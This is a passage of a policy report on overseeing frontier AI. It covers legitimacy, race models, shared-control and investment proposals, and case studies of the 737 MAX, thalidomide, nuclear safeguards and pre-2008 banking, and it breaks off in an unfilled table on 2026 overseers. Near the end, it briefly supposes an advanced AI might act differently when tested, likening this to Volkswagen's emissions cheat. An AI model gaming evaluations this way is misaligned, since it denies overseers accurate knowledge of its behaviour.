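This reply works better for some decisions than for others. Estimating the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe takes expertise. But suppose testers agree that the chance is 1% and that the model would probably cure several cancers. Their expertise gives them no special authority to decide whether the rest of the world should take that risk. Public representatives could set the acceptable risk in advance and let experts apply it. In an emergency, an official could halt a system at once and explain the decision a week later. A release can usually wait for consultation, so the need for speed is a weaker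 excuse for leaving the public out of that decision.

Somebody still has to choose the representatives. If every country had one vote, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would have as much say as India's 1.4 billion. If votes followed population, India and China would together have more than a third of them. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) argues that an institution's legitimacy depends partly on which communities have to accept its authority. A voting rule that satisfies Indian voters might be unacceptable to the American government, whose companies the overseer would need to control.

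### Whom do people trust?

In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in people's own governments ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not.

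Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and roughly three-quarters expected international law to play a part. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 72% said independent experts should test AI systems for safety.

These answers suggest that many people would distrust oversight by Washington or Beijing alone, but they are weaker evidence of support for any particular alternative. Pew asked about regulating the use of AI, which could include facial recognition or homework, and not about who should be able to veto a model that might kill everyone. Some people may trust the EU on AI because they like the EU. Respondents also did not have to choose between international law and a new medicine or a military lead for their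 country, and some who want international law may change their minds when faced with that choice.

Pew did not survey people in China, whose acceptance any global overseer would need. All three surveys took place before the Hugging Face break-in and the government's suspension of Fable 5. Even a perfect survey would measure only whether people believe an overseer has the right to rule.

### How exclusion can start a race

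Governments that are left out of a project can build their own. British and Canadian scientists contributed to the Manhattan Project, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that their governments had no part in its decisions and were denied the bomb after the war. Britain then built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, partly because it had been excluded and partly because its leaders wanted the status of a great power. Canada was also excluded but never built one.

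Critch and Krueger argue that AI could follow the same pattern. If only one party can control a powerful system, each has a reason to build it first and decide how people use it. They have less reason to race if they can share control. Critch and Krueger therefore want developers to design systems that can take account of several users' beliefs and values. They also want joint oversight by companies and governments to be easy and attractive. They claim only that this would relieve some of the pressure to race, because a government may want a system to itself even when it could have a share.

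#### The racing model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

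A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI is now more dangerous, so it also loses *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its choice when this loss equals the gain, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

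The table's values come from the model's formulas with *μ* = 1, so abandoning all safety is worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
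| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this table, disaster is more likely with more teams and less likely with less enmity between them. Sharing can reduce enmity. If the winner had to give its rivals half the benefits and some control, teams would no longer see a rival's success as a disaster.

More teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

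Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance of capabilities is always safest. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. If *e* is 1 and its lead is 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1.

The model assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster affects every firm equally. The model has no overseer, and it treats a team without rivals as perfectly safe because that team has no reason to cut corners. This ignores honest mistakes and the private ambitions that might lead an overseer to accept a risk. The model is therefore evidence about how many developers to have, and about sharing what they build, more than about how many overseers to have.

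#### Newer models of the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that fear of a shared catastrophe can fail to slow a race to be first. If every player suffers the same harm whoever causes the catastrophe, that harm gives nobody a reason to let a rival go first. Sharing the prize can remove the incentive to race, and making a developer personally liable can strengthen the incentive to be careful.

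In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much the prize matters. His model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies take 18 months to get there, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap between these two scenarios if Gan removes it before the other causes of racing. The share is lower if he removes the causes in another order or starts from a lower risk.

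These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted how strongly the companies respond to the contest until they raced at the speed he had assumed. If real companies race mainly because they are overconfident, sharing the prize would help less.

Rivals may sometimes hold back without sharing anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Both race if going beyond what is safe carries little risk, but they can both hold back if the risk is high, because each sees that the other would respond to a breach. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, so what the firms expect of each other matters.

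Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas ignorance made the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh let the firms watch and respond to each other over time. This is closer to a world with inspectors, where a government can resume its own project if it catches a rival cheating.

### Joining openly and building in secret

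A state could accept a seat on a shared oversight body while keeping a secret AI project. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992.

Sharing control gives a state something to lose if it is caught running a secret AI project. Suppose the project is worth 10 to the state if nobody finds it, but if it is discovered, the state would lose its access to the shared system, worth 30. The project is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. If access is worth 60, the chance has to be below about 14%. More generous sharing therefore allows for weaker inspection, but some inspection is always needed.

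A firm that cheats also gains more the longer it goes undetected. Suppose two firms have agreed to advance at half speed and one secretly goes at full speed. If its rival finds out after six months, the cheat is ahead by three months of full-speed work. After a year, the lead is twice as large.

Belfield gives two reasons to think secret projects would be hard to hide. A joint project has to tell its members when a training run will happen, how long it will take and how much computing power it will use, and it could share some of this with rivals. But this covers only the project's own work, and a member could train a model elsewhere. The largest runs may also soon need data centres that use as much power as a city of a million people, though, as Belfield acknowledges, this reason becomes weaker if developers learn to do more with less computing power.

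The objection therefore defeats a plan that relies on goodwill alone. It is weaker against a plan that combines shared control with inspection, because a state with a useful share has less reason to cheat and more reason to admit inspectors.

### Trading legitimacy against control

Belfield proposes four institutions. Three are for oversight: national rules for the largest training runs, an international agency to monitor them, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries whose rules the agency has certified. The fourth, a joint project of the United States, its allies and leading companies, would develop advanced AI.

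The chip agreement would give the international agency real power but make it somewhat less legitimate. A country that accepts inspectors because it cannot otherwise buy chips has consented under pressure, much as poor countries did in the Uruguay Round.

In a separate comparison, Belfield ranks allied, national and private AI projects by how legitimate, secure, safe, non-adversarial, peaceful, resistant to misuse and feasible they would be. He puts the allied project first on five of the seven criteria. The national project ranks first for security and the private one for feasibility, and the allied project ranks last for feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, and counting first places would be misleading because the allied project can deliver its other benefits only if it can be built.

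Belfield's high ranking for the allied project's legitimacy also depends on who is judging. He thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, so Chinese officials might see little difference between an allied project and an American one. He expects the American government to consult its allies and then decide for itself, because formal votes could cause gridlock or leave it outvoted. Allies could still threaten to leave, though this threat would be strongest while the project needed their money and chip-making equipment, and weaker once it had trained a powerful model on American soil.

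*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead proposes letting people everywhere buy shares in the companies that build AGI. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, but it would regulate them and could block a dangerous product. Bostrom hopes that foreign governments with a share of the profits and some votes would feel less need to race or to sabotage the leader. He thinks existing company law would make this quicker to set up than a new international organisation.

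Bostrom compares his plan with several others, including one based on Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The table shows how a few of these plans divide power.

| Design | Who has a say | Who makes the final decision | Why others might reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American national project | The American government | The American government | It leaves out about 96% of the world's people |
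| Belfield's allied project | Allies and companies, when consulted | The American government | Rivals are outside, and allies have no vote |
| Open global investment | Shareholders | The company, within the host government's rules | Poor people own few shares, and the host can restrict foreigners |
| Intelsat-style consortium | Member states, largely in proportion to what they invest and use | The members | Rich members have the most influence |

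None of these designs would prevent rival projects without a further agreement. The Soviet Union and its partners set up their own satellite network in response to Intelsat. Bostrom accepts that China might keep its own AI projects even if it owned shares in American companies, but he expects that shutting it out completely would give it stronger reasons to build rivals.

### Does ownership give real oversight?

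A shareholder's influence depends on the type of share they hold. In Bostrom's example, everyone could buy shares with one vote each, while founders might hold shares with 1,000 votes each. If investors around the world owned 900 million ordinary shares and the founders owned one million 1,000-vote shares, the founders would be entitled to about 0.1% of the profits but have 53% of the votes.

American officials can also limit how much of a sensitive company foreigners own, how they vote and what information they receive. Foreign shareholders might therefore learn of a dangerous model only after its release. Even if they learned of it earlier, they would probably have no vote on the release, because shareholders usually elect directors and do not vote on products.

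Owning shares also changes a party's incentives. In the earlier two-party model, each party's expected loss from a catastrophe was 5, so a government with nothing to gain would refuse the release. If the release would raise the value of its shares by 6, the government would approve it. Wide ownership could make a race less likely, but it could also win over some of the people most likely to object to a dangerous release.

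Bostrom's other mechanisms come closer to oversight. Foreign governments could regulate the company's products in their own countries, sue it for neglecting a public mission, or seize data centres on their territory. He also suggests giving several countries keys that keep the company's data centres running. With nine countries, for example, the data centres could stop if six withheld their signals. He proposes this mainly to protect investors from expropriation, but countries could also use the keys to stop a dangerous system if the agreement allowed it.

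In Bostrom's defence, the realistic alternatives to open investment may leave most people with even less influence and profit. He estimates that an American national project would distribute both more unequally across the world than share ownership does, even if every American had an equal say. That is a good argument about fairness, but fairer ownership doesn't make shareholders competent or willing inspectors, so open investment would still need separate overseers.

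### When companies have a seat at the table

Some people propose multi-stakeholder bodies, in which governments, companies, experts and campaign groups take part, to avoid both state control and shareholder control. Critics reply that companies dominate such bodies and that nobody is accountable for the result. If ten companies each send five people to an open meeting and ten charities can each afford to send one, company staff make up 50 of the 60 participants.

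In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, a forum that large technology companies had founded, saying it had not seen the forum change its member companies' attitudes. An October 2026 opinion piece in IPS Journal, which says that "when everyone is in charge, no one is", makes a similar complaint about a UN Security Council meeting on AI where company chiefs spoke but no campaign groups did.

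Oversight of the internet has a longer record. ICANN, a nonprofit based in California, coordinates the internet's domain names with the help of companies, governments and users. In 2019 it proposed removing the price limits on addresses ending in .org, which many charities use. More than 3,000 people and groups commented, nearly all of them against the change, but ICANN made it anyway. Later that year, the nonprofit that controlled .org agreed to sell the business to a private equity firm for over $1.1 billion. Campaigners protested, and California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse its consent. ICANN refused in April 2020.

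The public could comment on the price limits but could not keep them in place. The attorney general did have legal power over ICANN, as the same office now does over OpenAI. The political scientist Madeline Carr argued in 2015 that campaign groups can even strengthen the powerful in bodies like ICANN, because the groups' presence makes decisions look more legitimate.

Defenders can answer that the campaigners still drew attention to a sale that officials might otherwise have missed. In 2022 an independent panel found that ICANN had broken its own commitments to openness when it removed the price limits, so ICANN was held to account, though more than three years late. Leaving decisions to governments alone may not win wider acceptance either. In 2012, 89 states signed a revised telecommunications treaty, but the United States and many European countries refused, partly because they feared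 it would give governments more control of the internet.

Companies also know things about their models that nobody else does, so an AI overseer would be unwise to shut them out. It could hear their evidence without giving them a vote, pay for campaign groups to attend, and name the official who must make and defend each decision. *IPS Journal* reports that countries approve assessments under the OECD's anti-bribery convention by "consensus minus one", so a single objector cannot block a report. An AI body that used this rule could publish a critical report on a developer even if the developer's own government objected, though two allied governments could still block it together.

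## What do aviation, medicines, nuclear safeguards and banking show?

Governments have long checked airliners, medicines, nuclear plants and banks. Some of these industries have had one overseer and others several, and official inquiries have examined what went wrong when the checks failed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had both approved the aircraft in March 2017, so two overseers seemed to be protecting European passengers.

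Boeing employees did much of the FAA's work in certifying the 737 MAX. Like most aviation authorities, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's staff to check designs on its behalf, partly because they know the aircraft well. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing at first and 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a Boeing survey that month, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some raised safety concerns inside the company but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

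After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that heavy delegation need not compromise safety if the authority supervises it properly. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently, though several groups within the agency had each seen part of the problem. Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds. This made it much more aggressive, but Boeing did not update all the certification documents. MCAS was also missing from the pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand it.

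EASA could have provided a second opinion, but it relied heavily on the FAA. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports EASA's director, Patrick Ky, as saying that a 2011 agreement between the EU and the United States had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA approved. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says that the agency's staff had concentrated on the new features highlighted to them, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS as either new or critical.

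Suppose two authorities each catch 70% of the dangerous flaws in whatever they examine, and their errors are independent. If both examine an aircraft's whole design, together they catch 91%. If the second examines only a random fifth of the design, they catch about 74%, hardly more than the first would alone. If the manufacturer influences which fifth the second authority sees, the share caught could be even lower.

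This reliance continued after the first crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA told pilots how to respond if the nose kept pitching down, and EASA endorsed the instruction the same day. An FAA analysis then predicted 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Each country could have kept the 737 MAX out of its own airspace, but none grounded the fleet until the second crash.

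#### Who grounded it first

China acted the day after the Ethiopian crash. ch-aviation (2019) gives the hour of China's order, and Flight Safety Foundation's *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (2019) that of the European one. The table converts the times to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), assuming the FAA's time is Washington time.

| Authority | Grounding took effect | Hours after China |
|---|---|---|
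| China | 11 March 2019, 10:00 | 0 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019, 19:00 | 33 |
| United States | 13 March 2019, 19:00 | 57 |

Chinese officials acted on limited evidence. DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) quotes them as reasoning that both aircraft were new and had crashed during take-off, so the accidents had "some degree of similarity". The FAA wanted more data. On the evening of 12 March it said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, and that no other authority had sent it data that justified doing so. The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials that the two flights had followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, the position in which MCAS can operate. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon.

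*China's 737 move shows growing global aviation clout* (Oman Observer, 2019) reported that China had usually followed the FAA's lead, and suggested that the grounding order might help China in trade talks with Washington. FlightGlobal remarked that the industry could at first have attributed China's decision to politics. Independence from the American government may have helped Chinese officials act sooner, as may a wish to embarrass it. Their decision was right in this case, but an authority that acts on so little evidence will also ground more safe aircraft.

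The aircraft's return was slower. Wings lists four conditions EASA set for it: investigators had to understand the accidents well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them compulsory, it had to complete its own wider review of the design, and pilots had to receive adequate training. The wider review annoyed Boeing and some American officials, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing 737 MAX to Fly Again in Europe, Angering Some Crash Relatives* (2021).

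EASA ran its own flight and simulator tests. Its review found that damage to one bundle of wires could also push the nose down, and Boeing had to separate the wiring. EASA also banned the aircraft from some approaches requiring very precise navigation, because Boeing had not adequately tested how sensor failures would affect them. But EASA's pilots had limited access to Boeing's simulator during the pandemic, and for one type of failure they relied partly on other authorities' tests.

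EASA (2020) reports that about 20 experts worked on the review for about 20 months, or up to 33 person-years. The FAA allowed flights again in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, and outsiders could not easily tell how much of that delay was due to safety concerns and how much to bad relations with the United States.

Because the overseers shared one judgement before the crashes, having several made little difference until afterwards, when each could act without the FAA's permission and EASA examined the aircraft for itself.

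### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that pregnant women also took for morning sickness. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that West Germans were taking a million doses a day that year. Because so many people already used the drug abroad, the company regarded American approval as a formality.

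The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had recently joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law required proof that a drug was safe, but an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes how Kelsey used a loophole on 10 November, shortly before the deadline, by telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. The FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013) that the company's evidence looked "more like testimonials rather than scientific evidence".

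Kelsey began to ask whether thalidomide could harm an unborn child only after she read a report in a British medical journal, early in 1961, that linked the drug to nerve damage. She kept asking for better evidence while Richardson-Merrell pressed for approval. In November 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia connected the drug with severe birth defects. The German manufacturer withdrew it that month, and Richardson-Merrell dropped its application in 1962.

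According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), thalidomide harmed more than 2,500 babies in Germany but only 17 in the United States. The United States had about four times as many births each year as West Germany, so the same rate of harm would have affected more than 10,000 American babies.

The thalidomide comparison is mainly between countries with a competent overseer and countries with none. West Germany and Britain did not require an agency to approve a drug's safety before companies sold it. East Germany had an expert committee, which also refused thalidomide. But the United States would have gained nothing from its own agency if Kelsey had accepted foreign sales as proof of safety, much as EASA later accepted the FAA's work on MCAS.

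She may also have been an unusual reviewer. Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* calls it "a stroke of luck" that the application reached her. If only one reviewer in three would have resisted the company for a year, the United States had a two-in-three chance of approving the drug.

She could stop the company from selling thalidomide, but the law still let it give the drug to doctors for trials. More than a thousand American doctors received tablets, and some gave them to pregnant women. Officials who oversee AI could face a similar problem if they can block a model's release but not its use inside the company that built it.

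Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that these rules made Americans wait longer than the British for useful medicines. The people harmed by such delays are harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug.

#### When one country's mistake harms everyone

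Kelsey could protect Americans because thalidomide mainly harmed people in the countries that sold it. If regulators in nine of ten equally populous countries refused a dangerous pill, nine-tenths of the people would be safe from it. But if the product were an AI system that could kill everyone, the tenth regulator's approval would endanger people in all ten countries.

The nine refusals would still help if they stopped the developer from getting enough money, chips or customers to finish the system. But this is much less reliable than keeping a drug out of the shops, especially if the developer's own government wants the system.

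Kelsey's delay also worked because people in other countries took the drug first. When she asked for more evidence, nobody had proved that the drug caused birth defects, and the proof came from those people's babies. A regulator can learn from another country's mistake only if people survive to study it.

### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors try to find out whether anyone is diverting material for weapons before a government can use that material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for Belfield's proposed AI agency, works alongside a second inspectorate in most of the European Union and in Brazil and Argentina.

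Under the Euratom treaty of 1957, European Commission inspectors check that companies use nuclear material only for the purposes they have declared. The IAEA checks that governments without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. During negotiations over the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom alone would let Western allies inspect themselves. European governments wanted to keep Euratom, so they ended up with both sets of inspectors.

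At a fuel plant, for example, the operator reports how much uranium enters and leaves. Euratom collects these reports and passes the information to the IAEA. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anything is moved between visits. Under a 1992 agreement, the two inspectorates share equipment and follow a rule of "one job, one person", so two people don't read the same scale. Each inspectorate still evaluates the evidence and draws its own conclusion.

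An invented example shows how duplication reduces mistakes but takes more work. Suppose an inspection consists of ten one-day jobs, and each inspector has an independent 5% chance of getting each job wrong. In the table, we assume that two inspectors doing the same job notice and correct a mistake unless both make one.

| Arrangement | Inspector-days | Chance that a given job ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|
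| One inspectorate does every job | 10 | 5% |
| They divide the jobs and repeat two at random | 12 | about 4% |
| Both do every job | 20 | 0.25% |

Dividing the work saves eight days over full duplication but gives up most of the extra accuracy. It can still deter cheating, because an operator doesn't know which jobs the other inspectorate will repeat. If the inspectorates share a camera, a government that can feed it false pictures can deceive both at once. Their separate conclusions are therefore only partly independent unless each inspectorate can authenticate the data and take some measurements itself.

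Duplication also means that plant operators host more visitors and interrupt their work more often, and that governments pay for two staffs. The money might do more good elsewhere. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected the sites Iraq had declared but missed a secret weapons programme. A second team counting the same declared material would probably have missed the programme too. The IAEA later gained wider powers in many countries to look for undeclared work, and it began to use environmental samples and satellite images.

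#### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina were rivals, and neither had fully opened its nuclear programme to inspection. In 1991 they created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine plants, and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. Later that year the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement under which the IAEA also inspects. ABACC and the IAEA avoid unnecessary duplication but must reach separate conclusions, as is also the case with Euratom and the IAEA.

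Argentina and Brazil each have a reason to check the other carefully, since a bomb next door would threaten them most. The IAEA covers the risk that both governments agree to ignore each other's cheating, which ABACC alone could not.

In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see all of its new uranium-enrichment machines, saying it needed to protect the design. After months of talks, the two sides agreed to let inspectors track the uranium while panels hid much of the machinery. This worked because inspectors can often measure what goes into and out of such a plant. AI testers, however, may need to see the parts of a model that its developer wants to keep secret.

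There is no well-known case in which one of these paired inspectorates caught a government diverting material that the other had missed, so there is little evidence of how much the second inspectorate improves detection. Nobody can tell how many governments decided not to cheat because they expected to be caught. Double inspection more clearly helped build trust, because neighbours could check each other and the rest of the world did not have to rely on their assurances.

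The power to act is also much weaker than the power to inspect. The IAEA can report a violation to its member states and the UN Security Council, but it cannot close a plant. Euratom has more power to act. In 1990 the European Commission put a German nuclear-fuel company under outside administration for four months after the company broke the rules.

### American banking before 2008

American banks had many overseers. A bank could choose a national or state charter, or become a savings institution, which specialised in home loans. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised national banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings institutions. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and state officials supervised other banks or particular parts of them.

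A company could change its main federal supervisor by changing its charter. The Comptroller's office and the OTS depended on fees from the companies they supervised, so a supervisor that was too strict could lose income. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank from the Comptroller's office to the OTS. A Senate investigation later reported that one savings bank, Washington Mutual, paid at least 12% of the OTS's fees.

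Suppose three supervisors would let a bank borrow up to 10, 12 and 20 times its capital, respectively. The bank can borrow up to 20 times its capital if it can choose its supervisor, but only 10 times if it must satisfy all three. Having three supervisors is therefore no stricter than having only the most lenient one if the bank can choose among them.

Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found good evidence in 2014 that supervisors differ in this way. Many state banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, which let the researchers compare how both treated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. This shows that the choice of supervisor could make a real difference, but it does not prove that banks chose lenient ones. Countrywide had also made many of its bad loans before it changed supervisors.

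Washington Mutual had a second overseer, the FDIC, which would have to pay depositors if the bank failed and could not repay them. The FDIC worried about the bank's loans, but inspectors general found that the OTS had resisted its requests to examine them. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that a bank was unusually risky before it could get full access, but it needed that access to assess the risk. Its independence was of limited use because it had little power to examine the bank. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with about $307 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history.

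#### AIG

There was a different gap in the supervision of the insurance group AIG. State insurance officials supervised its American insurance companies but had no authority over its subsidiary AIG Financial Products. The subsidiary sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a loan or bond defaults. A law passed in 2000 had exempted most such contracts from regulation. But because AIG also owned a small savings bank, the OTS was responsible for supervising the whole group.

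By the end of 2007 the subsidiary had sold about $500 billion of this protection, much of it to European banks. It had not set aside enough money to pay if house prices fell sharply. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, concluded in 2011 that the OTS lacked the ability to supervise a company as large and complex as AIG, did not recognise the risk, and did not understand that its responsibility extended to the subsidiary. John Reich, a former director of the OTS, told the commission that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe.

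The Federal Reserve rescued AIG that month with an $85 billion loan, and the government's total commitment later rose to about $182 billion. Dozens of officials had nominally supervised AIG, but the one federal agency responsible for the group was too weak to do the job.

Gaps between overseers do not explain all of AIG's losses. Its life insurers lost more than $20 billion by lending out securities and investing the cash they received in mortgage bonds. State officials had clear authority over those insurers but did not prevent the losses.

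#### Merging in America, dividing in Britain

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which abolished the OTS and divided its work among the three remaining federal bank agencies. The act also made it harder for troubled banks to escape a supervisor by changing charter, and brought most swaps under regulation. A new council of regulators could place a large company such as AIG under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its failure might endanger the economy. Congress considered merging the federal bank supervisors into one agency but kept several.

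Britain had already tried a single supervisor, the Financial Services Authority. From 2001 it supervised banks, insurers and investment firms, so none of them could choose a more lenient British agency. It still failed to prevent the collapse of Northern Rock in 2007 or the near-collapse of Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008. In 2013 Britain split the authority into two agencies, one to oversee the financial safety of banks and insurers and the other how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

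The American government thus removed one overseer and the British government added one, each trying to fix the weaknesses of its existing system. It is hard to blame the American failures simply on the number of agencies, since Britain's single supervisor, which had clear authority over every bank, also underestimated the danger.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Independence | Power to block | Main gap | Speed | Did harm cross borders? |
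|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Low at first, because EASA relied on the FAA and the FAA on Boeing's staff | Each country could ban the aircraft from its airspace | MCAS | No grounding for 19 weeks after the first crash, then 57 hours between China and the United States | Yes, though each country could keep the aircraft out |
| Thalidomide | High, because Kelsey did not accept foreign sales as proof | The FDA could stop sales in the United States | Tablets given to doctors for trials | Kelsey held out for over a year | Little, where a country kept the drug out |
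| Nuclear inspections | Moderate, with shared equipment but separate conclusions | Weak, except for Euratom's power over companies | Undeclared sites | Inspectors aim to detect some diversions within about a month | No known case under double inspection, but a bomb could harm other countries |
| American banking | Low where supervisors depended on fees | Strong on paper, but divided | AIG's swaps, and the FDIC's limited access to Washington Mutual | Years to recognise the danger, then days to arrange a rescue | Yes, through banks and markets worldwide |

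Kelsey and EASA's later review team could both demand evidence, refuse permission until they got it, and keep their jobs whether or not the company was pleased. The number of overseers does not capture these strengths. The FDIC lacked the power to demand evidence at Washington Mutual, and some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA felt that they could lose their jobs if they displeased the company.

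The cases also suggest that a second overseer is most useful when it has its own authority over the whole product. If it must ask the first overseer for access, or checks only what the first has highlighted, it can raise confidence more than it improves safety. AI testing institutes that use a developer's data under voluntary agreements are in a position closer to EASA's in 2017 than in 2020.

### How far the comparison goes

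Inquiries usually study disasters, so they give a distorted picture of how often an arrangement fails. Suppose aviation authorities rely on each other's work for 100 aircraft, and one ends in disaster. The official report will describe that failure in detail, and hardly anybody will write about the other 99. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head pointed out that American airlines had carried about seven billion passengers in ten years with one death. Relying on foreign approvals had saved work and had long seemed safe.

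Selection bias affects the known successes too. People remember Kelsey for delaying thalidomide because the drug turned out to be dangerous. If it had been harmless, the same delay might have looked like needless bureaucracy, and historians would have had little reason to study her.

The effect of the number of overseers is also hard to separate from the effects of other differences. The FAA and EASA differed in their staff, laws and relationship with Boeing. West Germany and the United States had different drug laws as well as different agencies. Four cases are too few to establish which difference mattered most, though they can show how particular failures happened.

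AI overseers would have less time than aviation regulators. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it almost five years later, whereas Astra was released about a month after OpenAI first warned about it. The comparison with nuclear safeguards is also limited, because inspectors can weigh and seal uranium but can't do the same to an AI model.

In all four industries, governments improved their rules after people had been hurt or a secret had been exposed. EASA examined the 737 MAX properly after two crashes, and the IAEA changed its inspections after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered. None of these cases involved extinction. Overseers of an AI system that could kill everyone would have to make such changes after a warning, without the evidence that a disaster provides.

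Most of the products in these cases also behaved the same way whether or not they were being tested, but an advanced AI system might not. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. American and European regulators approved the cars for years because both relied on laboratory tests that the software could recognise. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported the discrepancy after measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

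## Who oversees the most capable AI systems in 2026, and how well has it worked?

Developers, governments and nonprofits share oversight of frontier AI systems through laws, contracts and informal requests. No agency examines these systems as closely as EASA examined the 737 MAX after its crashes. The table shows who could do what in early December 2026.

| Overseer | What it can see | Power to set conditions | Power to block or stop a system |
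|---|---|---|---|
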